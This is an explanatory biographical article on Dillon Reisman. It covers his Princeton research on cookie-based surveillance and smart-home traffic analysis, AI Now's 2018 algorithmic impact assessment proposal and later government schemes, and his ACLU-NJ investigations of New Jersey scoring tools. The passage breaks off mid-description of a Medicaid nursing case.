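# Dillon Reisman: from web-privacy research at Princeton to civil-rights law on government algorithms

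## Reisman's career in outline and his Princeton study of tracking cookies

Dillon Reisman is a computer scientist turned civil-rights lawyer who works on surveillance, data privacy and the software that government agencies use to make decisions about people. He studied computer science at Princeton University, where he wrote his senior thesis in 2014, and then worked as a software engineer on Google's privacy team. By 2016 he was back at Princeton as a research engineer at its Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP). He then became a research engineer at the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of artificial intelligence, and co-wrote a 2018 proposal there for reviewing government algorithms. In 2021, after earning a law degree at New York University, he joined the American Civil Liberties Union of New Jersey (ACLU-NJ) on a Skadden Fellowship, a program for new public-interest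 lawyers, to study how the state's automated systems affect residents' rights. An April 2024 copy of his ACLU-NJ biography lists him as a staff attorney whose docket includes public benefits, facial recognition and data privacy.

Reisman's first research examined how much a government could learn by reading advertising cookies as they crossed the internet. The project began as his thesis, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan explained when introducing Princeton CITP's April 2014 blog post, *Cookies that give you away*. The draft paper behind that post, also titled *Cookies that give you away* (Reisman, Englehardt and colleagues, 2014), had five Princeton authors, with Reisman named first. Steven Englehardt led the expanded version, and Jonathan Mayer of Stanford and Edward Felten of Princeton joined the team. Englehardt, Reisman and colleagues (2015) presented the final paper, *Cookies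 That Give You Away*, at the International World Wide Web Conference in Florence on May 20, 2015. The detailed figures below come from a December 2014 draft, which differs from the published paper only in minor ways, according to Princeton CITP's *How cookies can be used for global surveillance*.

### Third-party cookies and the eavesdropper

A cookie is a small piece of data that a server asks a browser to store and send back with each later request to that server. Most web pages also load material, such as advertisements and analytics scripts, from outside companies. These companies can store their own cookies, called third-party cookies, in the visitor's browser and read them back on other sites that load their material. Many of these cookies contain an identifier unique to one browser, which a company can use to build a profile of the visitor's browsing. Advertisers have tended to call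 this profile anonymous because the identifier doesn't include a name. Narayanan and Reisman (2017), in *The Princeton Web Transparency and Accountability Project*, reject the word because the purpose of tracking is to link a person's visits to one another, and anonymity would mean that nobody could do so.

In 2014 most web traffic still moved over HTTP, the web's unencrypted protocol, so anyone with access to the cables or routers could read the identifiers in cookies, as could the company that set them. Documents leaked in 2013 showed that the US National Security Agency (NSA) was doing this. It had tried to use a Google advertising cookie to link a person's ordinary browsing to their browsing over Tor, a network that hides a user's internet address. At least once, it had also used a Google cookie to single out a user for hacking.

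The leaks did not show how complete a picture such cookies could give of an ordinary person. A passive eavesdropper, who reads traffic without altering it, sees requests from millions of people mixed together. The obvious way to sort them is by IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection, but it changes when people move, when their provider reassigns it, and on mobile phones sometimes within minutes. Any single tracker might also appear on only a fraction of the pages a person visits.

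The Princeton team's answer was to chain trackers together. Suppose a user visits site A from one IP address, and A carries tracker X, whose cookie is "xxx". Later, from a second address, she visits site B, which carries tracker Y, whose cookie is "yyy". Nothing in the traffic connects the two visits. Then, from a third address, she opens site C, which carries both trackers, and her browser sends "xxx" and "yyy" during the same page load. The eavesdropper now knows that both cookies belong to one browser, which visited all three sites. This works even if A and B have no tracker in common. The example assumes that X and Y had already set their cookies and that the IP address stays constant for the few seconds a page takes to load.

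### How the team measured the attack

Whether the chaining works depends on how densely trackers overlap across the sites people visit. Englehardt, Reisman and colleagues could not obtain suitable records of real browsing, so in *Cookies that give you away* (2014) they simulated it in two ways. The more realistic profiles were based on search queries that AOL users had typed in spring 2006. The team chose people with 50 to 100 distinct queries, ran those queries through Google and visited the first five results for each, reasoning that people's interests change more slowly than the popularity of particular websites. For the cruder profiles, the team visited randomly chosen sites from the 500 most popular in a given country, as ranked by the traffic-measurement company Alexa.

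The team automated the browsing with OpenWPM, a tool the Princeton group had built to measure web privacy. It drives a full copy of Firefox and records the requests, responses and cookies. In June 2014 the team ran it on rented machines in Virginia, Dublin and Tokyo, with 25 simulated profiles for each combination of location, browsing model and browser setting. The crawls made nearly 100,000 page visits to 13,644 sites, and 13,266 of those sites loaded something from an outside host.

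Many cookies only store a language preference or a timestamp, so the team needed a test for the ones that identify a browser. A cookie counted if it lasted more than three months, kept the same value from visit to visit, had a value of constant length, and held a different value in every browser. The team also excluded any cookie whose values in two browsers were more than 55% similar. They chose strict conditions because they preferred to miss some identifiers rather than exaggerate the attack.

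The team built a graph for each simulated user from the remaining cookies. Its nodes are web addresses and cookie values. An edge connects two addresses if a request to one referred or redirected the browser to the other, which links the pieces of a single page load. An edge connects an address and a cookie value if the cookie was sent unencrypted with that request. Separate page visits can therefore be linked only through shared cookie values. The team then found the largest connected cluster and calculated what share of the user's page visits it contained. Visits outside that cluster were mostly isolated and would have been of little use to an eavesdropper.

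The last step was to work out where the traffic went, because an agency with wiretaps in one country sees only the traffic that passes through that country. The team traced the route to every host and looked up each router's location in a commercial database. Such databases make mistakes, so the team also checked whether each router had replied sooner than light in optical fiber would allow. A round trip takes at least 2 × distance × 1.52 ÷ *c*, where *c* is the speed of light in a vacuum and 1.52 is the fiber's refractive index, or about 51 milliseconds for a router 5,000 kilometers away. The check removed some routers that the database had placed in the United States but that had answered machines in Ireland and Japan in under five milliseconds.

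### What an eavesdropper could link

An eavesdropper who saw all the traffic could link 62.4% of the visits of a US user with an AOL-based profile. The figure leveled off after about 55 observed page visits, so the eavesdropper did not need a long wiretap. For US users who kept to popular sites, the figure was 72.9%. The paper's headline range of 62–73% comes from these two results.

An eavesdropper who saw all traffic could link 63.8% of visits by simulated users in Ireland and 59.6% in Japan. One who saw only US-bound traffic could link 12.8% and 20.9%. These users were browsing sites popular in their own countries, and their traffic reached the United States largely because the trackers were there. Englehardt and colleagues attribute the lower shares abroad to fewer outside companies per page, with an average of 62 on the popular US sites, 38 on the Japanese and 30 on the Irish. The number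 of trackers cannot be the whole explanation, because Irish pages had fewer than Japanese ones, yet an eavesdropper who saw all traffic could link more of the Irish visits.

Under the "one-end foreign" rule, the NSA could collect communications without a warrant if at least one party was outside the United States. The team modeled this for American users by keeping only the requests that left the country, and the largest cluster shrank to 0.9% of visits. Nearly a third of popular US sites triggered some foreign request, but such requests made up only 2% of the total, too few to form chains. The rule therefore limited how many visits could be linked through cookies, but almost a quarter of US page visits were still visible from abroad, and a person whose IP address never changed could be followed by that address without cookies.

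The team also tested what users could do to protect themselves, using the AOL-based profiles and an eavesdropper with a full view.

| Browser setting or tool | Share of visits linked |
|---|---|
| No protection | 62.4% |
| Do Not Track, a signal asking sites not to track | No significant change |
| HTTPS Everywhere, which requests encrypted pages where they exist | 46.1% |
| Blocking third-party cookies from sites the user has not visited | 43.9% |
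| Blocking all third-party cookies | 30.2% |
| Ghostery, which blocks requests to listed trackers | 24.2% |

HTTPS Everywhere raised the share of requests that were encrypted from 12.7% to 34.0%, but nearly half of the visits could still be linked. It also would not have helped much if only a few trackers had switched to encryption. In the April draft, Reisman and colleagues calculated that about 90% of trackers would have to stop sending readable identifiers before the linked share fell below half.

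To see how easily an eavesdropper could attach a name to a pseudonymous cluster of visits, the team opened accounts where possible on 50 popular US sites and looked for personal details on unencrypted pages. They found a first name, full name, username or email address on 56% of the sites, and a username or email address, which usually points to one person, on 42%. Of the 50 sites, 44 encrypted the login page, but only 19 kept the encryption on afterwards. The film database IMDb returned users to an unencrypted page that showed their full name. All 25 simulated US users who browsed popular sites had at least five of the leaking sites in their main cluster, and a single leak would be enough to link a name to every visit in it.

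### Why the first draft reported 90%

Princeton CITP gave a larger number in a 2014 blog post, reporting that an eavesdropper could link 90% of a user's page visits. Most of the difference comes from which visits were counted. The April crawls covered 65 simulated users and 15,225 page visits, but the 90% refers only to the 10,138 visits that involved an identifying cookie. Princeton CITP noted in the post that it had left out the other pages, which it described as a minority and which made up a third of the total. As a share of all 15,225 visits, the same result would be roughly 60%, close to the 62% in the December draft, which counted every page with outside content.

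The test for whether a cookie could identify a user also became stricter. In April the team rejected a cookie only if its values in different browsers were more than 90% similar, but by December it had lowered that threshold to 55%. It had also changed its measuring software and linking graph, so the results cannot be compared exactly. The drop from 90% to 62% is not evidence that tracking declined between the two drafts, and the later figure is the better one to quote.

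### Limits of the study, and what has changed since

According to both drafts, the Tor Browser, properly configured, probably defeats the attack, because the same tracker receives a different cookie on each site. The team simulated its users and did not measure how often real people are logged in to the sites that leak their names, though it suspected from anecdotal evidence that the number was high. The geographic results depend on location data that can be wrong even after the speed-of-light check. The team also proposed linking cookies without any IP address, by watching for pairs that repeatedly appear within a second of each other, but did not test the idea because that would have required large-scale records of real traffic.

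The attack required unencrypted traffic and third-party cookies. Both were still common when Narayanan and Reisman returned to the subject. The New York Times still showed logged-in readers' email addresses on unencrypted pages in September 2016, and about a quarter of unencrypted sites would have had trouble switching to HTTPS because of the outside companies on their pages. Safari was the only major browser that blocked third-party cookies by default.

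Encryption has since spread much further than cookie blocking. Google reports that well over 90% of pages opened in Chrome now load over HTTPS. Safari began blocking all third-party cookies by default in 2020, and in 2022 Firefox began keeping separate cookies for each site by default, much as the Tor Browser did. Google planned for years to remove third-party cookies from Chrome, but abandoned the plan in 2024 and confirmed in 2025 that they would stay. The 62% figure therefore describes the web in 2014 and is a poor guide to what a passive eavesdropper could link today. It is less informative about the trackers themselves, which can still read their own cookies even when the connection is encrypted.

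### Other research at Princeton

Reisman's next work on eavesdropping examined what an observer can learn from encrypted traffic, since encryption hides a message's contents but not its timing or size. For *A Smart Home is No Castle*, Apthorpe, Reisman and Feamster (2017) connected a sleep monitor, a security camera, a smart power outlet and an Amazon Echo speaker to a small laboratory router and recorded the traffic. All four devices encrypted their data, but an observer could still separate the streams by destination server, often identify the device from the domain names it looked up, and then watch its traffic rate. The sleep monitor's traffic peaked when the user went to bed at 12:30 a.m., got up briefly at 6:30 and rose at 9:15. Four devices are a small sample, but the method relied on each device doing only one or two things, which is true of most such products.

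A larger team tested remedies in a follow-up paper, *Spying on the Smart Home* (Apthorpe, Reisman and colleagues, 2017). The team found that shaping the traffic so that its rate no longer depends on what people are doing could protect a household with about 40 kilobytes per second of extra bandwidth.

Another 2017 paper, *When the cookie meets the blockchain* (Goldfeder, Kalodner and colleagues, 2017), with Reisman as third author, treated the trackers themselves as the adversary. It examined 130 online shops that accepted Bitcoin and found that at least 53 passed payment details to outside companies. Bitcoin records every transaction in a public ledger, so a tracker that knows the approximate price and time of a purchase can often find the matching entry and connect it to the buyer's cookie. Some buyers first mix their coins with other people's to hide where they came from. The researchers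 made purchases with mixed coins and looked at 25 pairs of purchases in which one tracker had received data about both. In 20 of them, the tracker could still identify the buyer's wallet.

Reisman also used the group's crawls to study how websites vary what they show to different people. In *A Peek at A/B Testing in the Wild*, he examined experiments run through Optimizely, a service that lets a site test different versions of a page on its visitors and whose code publicly exposes each experiment. He found about 51,000 experiments on 3,306 sites. One software vendor had labeled visitors from eight countries as likely to pay. News sites were testing headlines with quite different slants. A later Princeton CITP post, *All the News That's Fit to Change*, found more than one headline for a quarter of the articles in a collection from 25 news sites.

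Reisman also wrote for lawyers during this period. In *Where Is Your Data, Really?*, an article for the legal publication Lawfare, Reisman (2017) argued against laws that would require companies to keep users' data inside national borders. A single email account may exist in several copies, split across machines in different countries and moved as demand changes. He criticized a federal appeals court for treating the location of one Microsoft server in Ireland as the location of the data, though he conceded that the outcome may have been convenient.

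By 2017 his interests had widened beyond tracking. Narayanan and Reisman open their chapter with machine learning, including its use in predictive policing and in forecasting whether a defendant will reoffend, and warn about systems that absorb human prejudice and make decisions nobody can explain. They had also come to think that measurement could by itself change behavior. After a 2014 study exposed a hidden tracking technique on more than 5% of the top 100,000 sites, the company AddThis dropped it under public pressure. Crawlers can do that kind of research because a site has to send its code to every visitor's browser, but a public agency can run a risk score on its own computers without sending its code to anyone.

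## AI Now and the 2018 proposal for algorithmic impact assessments

Reisman took up this problem at the AI Now Institute, then part of New York University. *Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, published in April 2018, proposed a way to review automated decision systems, meaning software, statistical models or scored questionnaires that public agencies use to make or guide decisions about people. American agencies were already using them to rate teachers, match students to schools, decide where to send police and predict whether defendants would reoffend. Reisman was the report's first-named author and wrote it with the law professor Jason Schultz and AI Now's founders, Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker.

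Few agencies had a legal duty to disclose these systems, so the public depended on journalists, researchers and public records requests to learn about them. The agencies themselves often knew little about the systems. When a University of Maryland class requested records on criminal risk assessment algorithms in all 50 states, the students sometimes had to explain to records officials what such an algorithm was. The four authors argued that such agencies would struggle to notice errors or bias in their own decisions. They proposed the algorithmic impact assessment (AIA), a public review of a system's likely effects that an agency would begin before acquiring the system.

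### Earlier kinds of impact assessment

The idea came mainly from environmental law. US federal agencies have to evaluate how a proposed action, such as building a highway, would affect the environment, and publish an environmental impact statement. Reisman and colleagues conceded that these statements had not ended environmental damage, but credited them with making agencies more sensitive to it and informing the public about complicated science.

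A second model was the data protection impact assessment, which European law requires of companies and public bodies whose handling of personal data carries high risks. They do not have to publish these assessments, and the process gives outside researchers no role and individuals no way to contest the result. The AIA would apply only to public agencies and would add all three. It also drew on the "algorithmic impact statements" that the legal scholar Andrew Selbst had proposed for predictive policing in 2017, but would cover any public agency.

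### The process, step by step

1. The agency publishes its definition of "automated decision system", even if it believes that it has none, so that the public can judge whether the definition is reasonable.
2. It discloses each existing and proposed system, including the system's purpose, its reach, the agency's rules for using it and the timetable.
3. It assesses each system for inaccuracy, bias and harm to particular communities, and explains how it would deal with any problems. It writes a detailed version for experts and a plain summary for everyone else.
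4. It sets out how outside researchers will get access once the system is running, for example within six months.
5. The public comments, either on each document separately or on all of them together.
6. People who believe that the agency hid a system, assessed it badly or accepted an overbroad secrecy claim can take the matter to an oversight body or a court.
7. The agency renews the assessment on a regular schedule. The authors suggested every two years, with only a light update if little had changed.

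The first four steps have to happen in that order, and before the agency makes its final decision to use a new system.

The authors wanted qualified researchers involved because few residents have the time or skill to test a system, and because some problems are invisible in any single case. An explanation of one police stop in New York would not have revealed that more than 80% of the people stopped were Black or Latino men. Researchers would often need only a system's inputs and outputs and basic information about the algorithm, not its source code. Reisman's web crawls had similarly recorded what trackers sent and received, but here the agency would have to supply the data. It would also keep a public log of who had access.

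Most of this outside scrutiny would come after a system was in use. The agency's main evidence when deciding whether to adopt it would be its own assessment, which might rely heavily on the vendor's tests. Commenters could ask for an earlier outside review if the assessment looked inadequate, but the framework did not guarantee one.

### Palantir in New Orleans

The authors applied their argument to New Orleans, where the data analysis company Palantir had donated its platform to the police under an agreement dated February 2012. Because it was a donation, the arrangement was less visible to the City Council than a purchase would have been. Quartz reported that the city secretly used the software for predictive policing for six years, until an investigation by The Verge exposed it. The mayor's office then let the contract expire.

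Police in Seattle had obtained a surveillance drone through a federal grant, and local police foundations had paid for surveillance technology in New York and Los Angeles. A review that applied only to agency purchases would have missed these acquisitions, so Reisman and colleagues wanted assessments to cover every system before deployment, however an agency acquired it.

Under the framework, the New Orleans police would have had to publish a definition that covered predictive policing, disclose the Palantir software, assess whether it could reinforce racial bias, and plan how to give researchers access. Residents and council members could have objected before the police first used the software, and gone to an oversight body or a court if the department dismissed their concerns. A two-year renewal cycle would have brought the software up for review twice before 2018.

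The authors thought the city might then have rejected the software outright. That assumes the police would have complied. A department that used a program secretly for six years might also have left it off a disclosure list, and residents cannot challenge an omission they do not know about. The framework would have given them grounds to complain, but probably only after a journalist had found the program.

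### Deciding which systems count

A definition that is too broad would create too much paperwork for agencies. The authors wrote that an agency should not have to assess a spell-checker because an official used it on meeting notes. A definition that is too narrow could leave out systems that assign school places or housing. They wrote that an education agency's definition should include, for example, the Educational Value-Added Assessment System, which many school districts used to score teachers.

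They also warned against copying European data protection law's definition of automated profiling, which concerns the evaluation of individuals. Some predictive policing tools forecast crime by location and do not profile anyone, but they can lead police departments to send more officers to some communities than to others. The assessment also had to cover more than the software, since a risk score's effect on defendants depends on how much a judge relies on it.

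Under this plan, each agency would write its own definition. A school system and a police department could each use language suited to their work, but the agency under review would also decide, at least at first, what the review covered. As a safeguard, the public could see the definition and contest it.

### Trade secrets in government purchasing

Many agencies buy their systems from private companies, which may invoke trade secrecy, the claim that details of a product are confidential business information. Reisman and colleagues accepted that some parts of a system have commercial value, but doubted that trade secrecy could cover the system's existence, the agency's reason for buying it or the results of the agency's own assessment.

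They proposed that an agency secure disclosure terms before it signs a contract, because it can still choose another vendor then and may not get the same concessions later. At a minimum, they argued, the contract should make the vendor waive secrecy over information about testing, validation, performance and unequal effects on different groups. A court can order disclosure in a particular case, as New Jersey's courts later did over facial recognition, but a waiver would cover everyone the system affected without requiring a lawsuit.

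The authors expected vendors that were open about their products to gain an advantage over their competitors. This is plausible where several companies want the contract, but less so where only one company sells what the agency needs or where the product is free, as it was in New Orleans. Bunnell (2021) also wrote in *Remedying Public-Sector Algorithmic Harms* that even a seriously flawed algorithm may escape scrutiny, because courts protect trade secrets strongly and state open records laws are weak. He proposed that states and cities regulate these systems through an independent agency rather than leave each purchasing office to negotiate on its own.

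### Harms that are hard to count, and who pays

The 2018 report distinguishes two kinds of harm. A harm of allocation denies people a resource or an opportunity, as when a lender refuses mortgages to everyone in a zip code. A harm of representation reinforces a group's subordinate status. The report gives the example of Google's photo service, which had labeled pictures of Black people as gorillas. Most research on algorithmic bias had focused on allocation, which is easier to measure.

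Officials may also misjudge how a project will affect communities they do not know well. The authors took their example from environmental assessment, the main model for their proposal. An assessment of a planned highway in Corpus Christi, Texas, did not show that the road would further segregate a historically Black neighborhood, and residents later reached a multimillion-dollar settlement with the Federal Highway Administration. The authors hoped that public comment would catch such mistakes, though the environmental process had not caught this one.

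Funding was the least settled part of the plan. Outside audits could become an "unfunded tax" on researchers and communities, while in-house auditors might side with the agencies they worked for. The authors suggested an independent oversight office similar to an inspector general's, support for community boards that would review research proposals, or a fund to pay outside auditors. They did not choose among these options or estimate their costs.

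### Taking the proposal to lawmakers

On April 10, 2018, Reisman, Whittaker and Crawford presented the plan to a wider audience in an article for the national ACLU, *Algorithms Are Making Government Decisions*. To explain why auditors should come from several disciplines, they used the example of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which helps officials in Pennsylvania judge the risk that a child will suffer abuse or neglect. Different researchers had studied how the tool made predictions, how county employees used them and what happened to the families. The report had left some room for negotiation over trade secrets, but in the article they argued that vendors should have to waive secrecy over anything needed for oversight.

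Reisman gave a simpler account in an interview for Apolitical's *New York writes new rules to rein in government by algorithm*. He called it a matter of "fundamental justice" that people know when an algorithm is helping make a major decision about them and be able to contest its use. He also said public servants were experts on their own processes and needed to stay aware of what their systems were doing.

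In May 2018, under a new local law, New York City's mayor convened a task force to recommend rules for the city's automated decision systems. That August, AI Now joined civil-rights groups, public defenders and academics in a letter to the task force, available as the Brennan Center's *New York City’s Automated Decision Systems Task Force* (2018). Reisman did not sign the letter, but it cited the April report and recommended that agencies perform AIAs, preferably before they bought or built a system.

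The signatories went further than the April report. They wanted one definition for the whole city and a public list of excluded systems, with the reasons for each exclusion. They asked for a permanent independent body with enforcement powers, and for a right to sue over discriminatory decisions. A person who asked for an explanation would get an answer within 20 days, or within five business days if the decision concerned something critical such as public benefits.

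### What governments adopted

The table compares the 2018 framework with three later schemes: the New York task force's recommendations of November 2019, Canada's mandatory assessment for federal departments, and the rules that the US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) set for federal agencies in April 2025.

| 2018 element | New York task force | Canada | US federal agencies |
|---|---|---|---|
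| Agency publishes its definition | No agreed definition; criteria for ranking systems by priority | Central government sets the scope | OMB defines "high-impact" AI |
| Public disclosure of each system | Highest-priority systems first, where the law permits | Departments publish assessment results | Annual inventory of AI uses, with exceptions |
| Self-assessment before use | Recommended for priority systems, with no firm deadline | Required, once in design and again before launch | Required for high-impact AI |
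| Outside researchers' access | At the agency's discretion | Peer review that varies with impact level; no general right of access | Independent review inside the agency; no right of access |
| Public comment on the assessment | Where legal and feasible | Questions about consultation; no set comment period | Public feedback where appropriate; no set comment period |
| Route to challenge the agency | Inquiries and existing appeals; no agreement on enforcement | Recourse against individual decisions | Appeals against individual decisions |
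| Renewal | No fixed schedule | Scheduled, at intervals the department chooses | Periodic updates |

The New York City Automated Decision Systems Task Force (2019) spent much of its time on the problem shown by the earlier spell-checker example, how broadly to define an automated decision system. The local law covered any computerized algorithm that helped someone make a decision, which could include adding up a column in a spreadsheet. Some members wanted to keep the definition broad so that nothing important escaped, while others thought this would make any rule unworkable, and they never agreed on a replacement. They also disagreed about whether they needed to examine the city's actual systems, and eventually looked at four, from the transportation, police, education and fire departments.

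The task force recommended a central office to guide agencies and a process for assessing systems for unequal effects on protected groups. It thanked AI Now, among others, for submitting comments, but did not credit the AIA proposal for any recommendation. Members could not agree whether the central office should have enforcement powers. Most accepted that proprietary restrictions kept important information from the public, and they left the matter for further study. The law did not require the city to follow the task force's recommendations.

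The next month, AI Now responded with a shadow report, *Confronting Black Boxes* (Richardson, 2019), which gave a separate history of the task force and separate recommendations, including some for specific agencies. Richardson had also helped draft and edit the 2018 framework.

Canada went further by making an assessment compulsory. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a department must complete one and release the results before it puts a system into production. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* is a questionnaire with 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 75. The risk score places the system in one of four impact levels, and higher levels have stricter requirements, such as those for peer review and human involvement. A department that earns at least 80% of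 the mitigation points can deduct 15% from its risk score. A project with 90 risk points would score 53% and fall into Level III, "high impact", but the deduction would lower its score to about 45% and move it to Level II.

The questionnaire makes systems easier to compare, which was also a goal of the 2018 proposal, but it rewards some of the ignorance that the proposal raised as a concern. The instructions tell officials who do not know an answer to choose the lowest-scoring option, which makes the system look safer when the question is about risk. Trade secrecy also remains a problem. The instructions advise departments to ask their lawyers whether a license would limit their ability to access and test a proprietary system.

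Kaye (2024), in *AI Governance on the Ground*, found that Canada's employment and transportation agencies and the Royal Canadian Mounted Police were among the users of the process. Outside government, an immigration lawyer reads the published assessments to understand how algorithms affect his clients' cases, according to a summary of the research from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. Canada's tool and AI Now's proposal share a name and both date from 2018, but this does not show that one led to the other. Corriveau, writing as a government adviser that year, described the tool's design in *The Government of Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment* and did not mention AI Now.

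The US federal rules are narrower in a different way. OMB's memorandum, M-25-21, applies its strictest requirements to AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system and assess its impact before deploying it, and they had until April 2026 to document their compliance. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement in some circumstances. The "principal basis" test could exclude a score that officials treat as one factor among several, whereas the 2018 proposal would have included any system that played a significant role. The memorandum also binds only federal agencies, so it does not regulate city police departments, state benefits offices, or the scoring tools that Reisman later investigated in New Jersey.

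### Assessment without consequences

Reisman and colleagues had warned that an AIA could become "a checkbox that agencies mark off and forget", and compared the danger to workplace training on sexual harassment. To prevent this, they relied on the right to challenge an agency. In all three later schemes, that right is missing or limited to individual decisions. A person may be able to appeal a denied benefit, but the schemes offer no dedicated way to force an agency to redo a poor assessment or stop using the system.

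*Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments* (Watkins, Moss and colleagues, 2021) compared assessments in five fields, including human rights and the environment. It concluded that institutions construct "impacts" as stand-ins for harm so that they have something to record and act on. These impacts may differ from the harm people actually suffer. For instance, an agency could report the difference in error rates between two groups without recording what it was like to lose an income while appealing an error.

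They also argued that an assessment creates accountability only if the agency has to answer to someone who can demand changes. Public comment does not by itself give the public that power, and identifying a harm does not oblige anyone to repair it. Earlier research had found that environmental assessments could help development projects go ahead, even though the law aimed to balance development against environmental interests. The 2018 framework partly meets this criticism because it named an oversight body or a court as the place to bring a challenge, but it left lawmakers to settle the body's powers and budget.

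Watkins and colleagues thought the idea of algorithmic impact assessments was still open enough for careful design to improve it, and they declined to recommend a single model. They also found little empirical evidence on whether assessments would work, or were even desirable, as a way to govern algorithmic systems.

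## Investigating New Jersey's government algorithms from 2021

As a law student in New York University's Technology Law and Policy Clinic, Reisman represented advocacy groups that opposed flawed and biased technology in the criminal legal system, according to his ACLU of New Jersey biography. He also co-founded a student group, Rights Over Tech, and interned at ACLU-NJ. He returned to ACLU-NJ in 2021 as a Skadden Fellow and created the Automated Injustice Project there, according to Skadden Fellowships.

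The ACLU of New Jersey publicly launched the project on August 2, 2022. In the announcement, Reisman said it would uncover government algorithms, explore how they affected residents, press for comprehensive oversight and "at times, question whether they should be used at all". It started with facial recognition, Medicaid budgeting tools, pretrial risk assessments, and a risk assessment for survivors of domestic violence.

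The 2018 framework would have made agencies disclose such systems, but in New Jersey the project had to search for them, partly through requests under the state's Open Public Records Act. Reisman called the government "effectively a black box" in a 2022 interview with the news company Advance Local Media, also published by Government Technology as *ACLU Explores Potential Rights Violations from Algorithms, AI*. He said officials should publish the information without waiting for a request, because outsiders who know little about a system struggle to ask the right questions.

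The project's campaign page, the ACLU of New Jersey's *Automated Injustice*, describes all the systems as replacing human judgment with automated decision-making. That overstates the role of the three scoring tools, because an assessor, a nurse or a judge still takes part in each decision, though the score can determine much of it beforehand.

### The domestic violence assessment

Recipients of WorkFirst New Jersey, the state's cash assistance program, must meet work requirements and help the authorities collect child support from the other parent. They can receive cash for no more than 60 months in their lifetime. These rules can be dangerous for someone escaping an abuser. The Family Violence Option, part of the 1996 federal welfare law, lets states waive them. New Jersey offers four waivers, covering the time limit, work, child support and access to emergency assistance.

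An assessor decides which waivers to recommend with the help of a questionnaire from Rutgers University. Postmus, Hetling and colleagues (2017), in *New Jersey Assessment of Domestic Violence Risk and Impact*, published the form with its scoring guide. It has 118 numbered items, but some only determine which question comes next, and others are open-ended or leave space for notes. The scoring works as follows:

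1. Most questions about abuse ask how often something happened in the past six months, with answers from 0 (never) to 4 (very often). For some grave acts, such as choking, a single "yes" is worth four points.
2. The assessor adds up the answers for each of six types of abuse and rates each total low, moderate or high.
3. The assessor converts the six ratings into points, using the table below, and adds them together.
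4. A result of 0 to 2 means no waivers, 3 to 7 leaves the choice to the assessor, and 8 or more means all waivers.
5. A second scale covers depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress and substance use. A score of 0 means no waivers, 1 leaves the choice to the assessor, and 2 or more means every waiver except the one for child support.

| Type of abuse | Low | Moderate | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional | 0 | 1 | 2 |
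| Financial | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Physical, sexual, stalking or through technology (each) | 0 | 4 | 8 |

Suppose a man very often insults his partner, puts down her family, humiliates her and tells her she is a bad parent, but does nothing else on the list. Her answers add up to 16, a moderate rating worth 1 point, so she gets no waivers. Even the maximum of 2 points for emotional abuse would not change that. If he has also shoved her, even "rarely", she gets 4 more points and the assessor may grant waivers. By contrast, on the emotional health scale, feeling nervous on "several days" in the past two weeks is enough that the assessor can grant them.

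The guide has no formula for combining the two scales. The assessor writes a recommendation and a reason for each waiver, and may consider other information. The county welfare agency then grants or refuses the waiver, as the State of New Jersey explained in a 2024 appeal decision. An assessment normally lasts six months under the New Jersey Administrative Code.

The published guide also has errors. A total of exactly 5 for stalking, or 8 for abuse through technology, falls between the low and moderate bands, so the assessor has to guess whether to give it zero points or four. The guide also adds four points to the score for an abuser's access to the victim if he is in jail, which seems backwards, although that score only informs the assessor's discretion.

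In an article for ACLU-NJ, Reisman described the tool's form, the rules it can waive and its three possible outcomes. He objected that the tool left little room for open-ended discussion. The form includes several open-ended questions, but the answers do not change the score. It was still unclear whether the tool treated survivors fairly and respected their dignity. Records requests had begun to show how the state used it, but Reisman reported no figures on who received or was refused waivers. The information was harder to collect because each county runs the benefits separately.

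His larger objection was to the policy itself, which a better questionnaire would not fix. He argued that the state was separating survivors it considered "believable" or "worthy" from the rest, in a cash assistance program that reached only 16 of every 100 families in poverty.

The designers standardized the process because staff at domestic violence organizations said in focus groups that the earlier assessment was too subjective, and welfare staff did not understand how assessors reached their ratings. Clients usually got either every waiver or none. *Assessing Domestic Violence under the Family Violence Option* (Johnson, Steiner and colleagues, 2017) describes how the team consulted 48 staff members in these groups, borrowed questions from validated scales and tested a draft on 237 assessments in four counties. The team gave more weight to physical abuse, sexual abuse and stalking because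 of the greater risk of injury.

In *Creating a Tool for Assessing Domestic Violence Risk and Impact*, Steiner, Johnson and colleagues (2019) acknowledge that critics fault formula-based assessments for reducing professional discretion. The New Jersey tool keeps some discretion, and publishing it lets a survivor or her lawyer check the calculation. But the team managed to interview only two clients during the pilot, and its main statistical method, which identified questions that could be dropped, cannot show whether the right people receive waivers.

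### How Medicaid assessments become care

The project examined two uses of scoring in New Jersey's Medicaid program, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes or disabilities. One is the New Jersey Comprehensive Assessment Tool (NJCAT), which determines how much the state will spend on services for an adult with a developmental disability. The tool dates from 1999, but the state began using it to allocate resources only in 2013, according to a review by service providers, ABCD's *NJCAT A Review* (2023).

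The assessment covers self-care, behavior and medical needs. The answers determine the person's tier, which sets their annual budget, according to the New Jersey Division of Developmental Disabilities' *NJ Comprehensive Assessment Tool (NJCAT)*. The main tiers run from A to E, and people with high medical or behavioral needs get an "a" added to their tier. Under the 2024 rates from the New Jersey Division of Developmental Disabilities (2023), annual budgets in its Community Care Program ranged from $64,798 for tier A to $518,222 for tier Ea. The budget was $169,952 for tier C and $286,196 for tier Ca, a difference of $116,244.

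These amounts are public, but the project complained that the formula behind a person's budget was secret, which made an unfair result nearly impossible to challenge. A person can ask for a reassessment and appeal if the state refuses, according to the bulletin *Reassessments and Your Rights*, but an appeal is hard to argue without knowing how the answers produced the tier. In its unsigned August 2022 article, the ACLU of New Jersey said it was still requesting records about the NJCAT. The article's examples of people harmed by faulty formulas came from Arkansas and Idaho, and it did not show that the same had happened in New Jersey.

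The other use of scoring was for private-duty nursing, which is continuous care at home for children with complex medical needs. The project's client here, J.R., was born prematurely in February 2019, spent six months in intensive care, and then received nursing at home 24 hours a day. In November 2020 her Medicaid insurer, Horizon NJ Health, told her mother that it would reduce this to eight hours. *J.R. v. Horizon NJ Health* (2024), a decision of New Jersey's Appellate Division, describes how the insurer reached that number.

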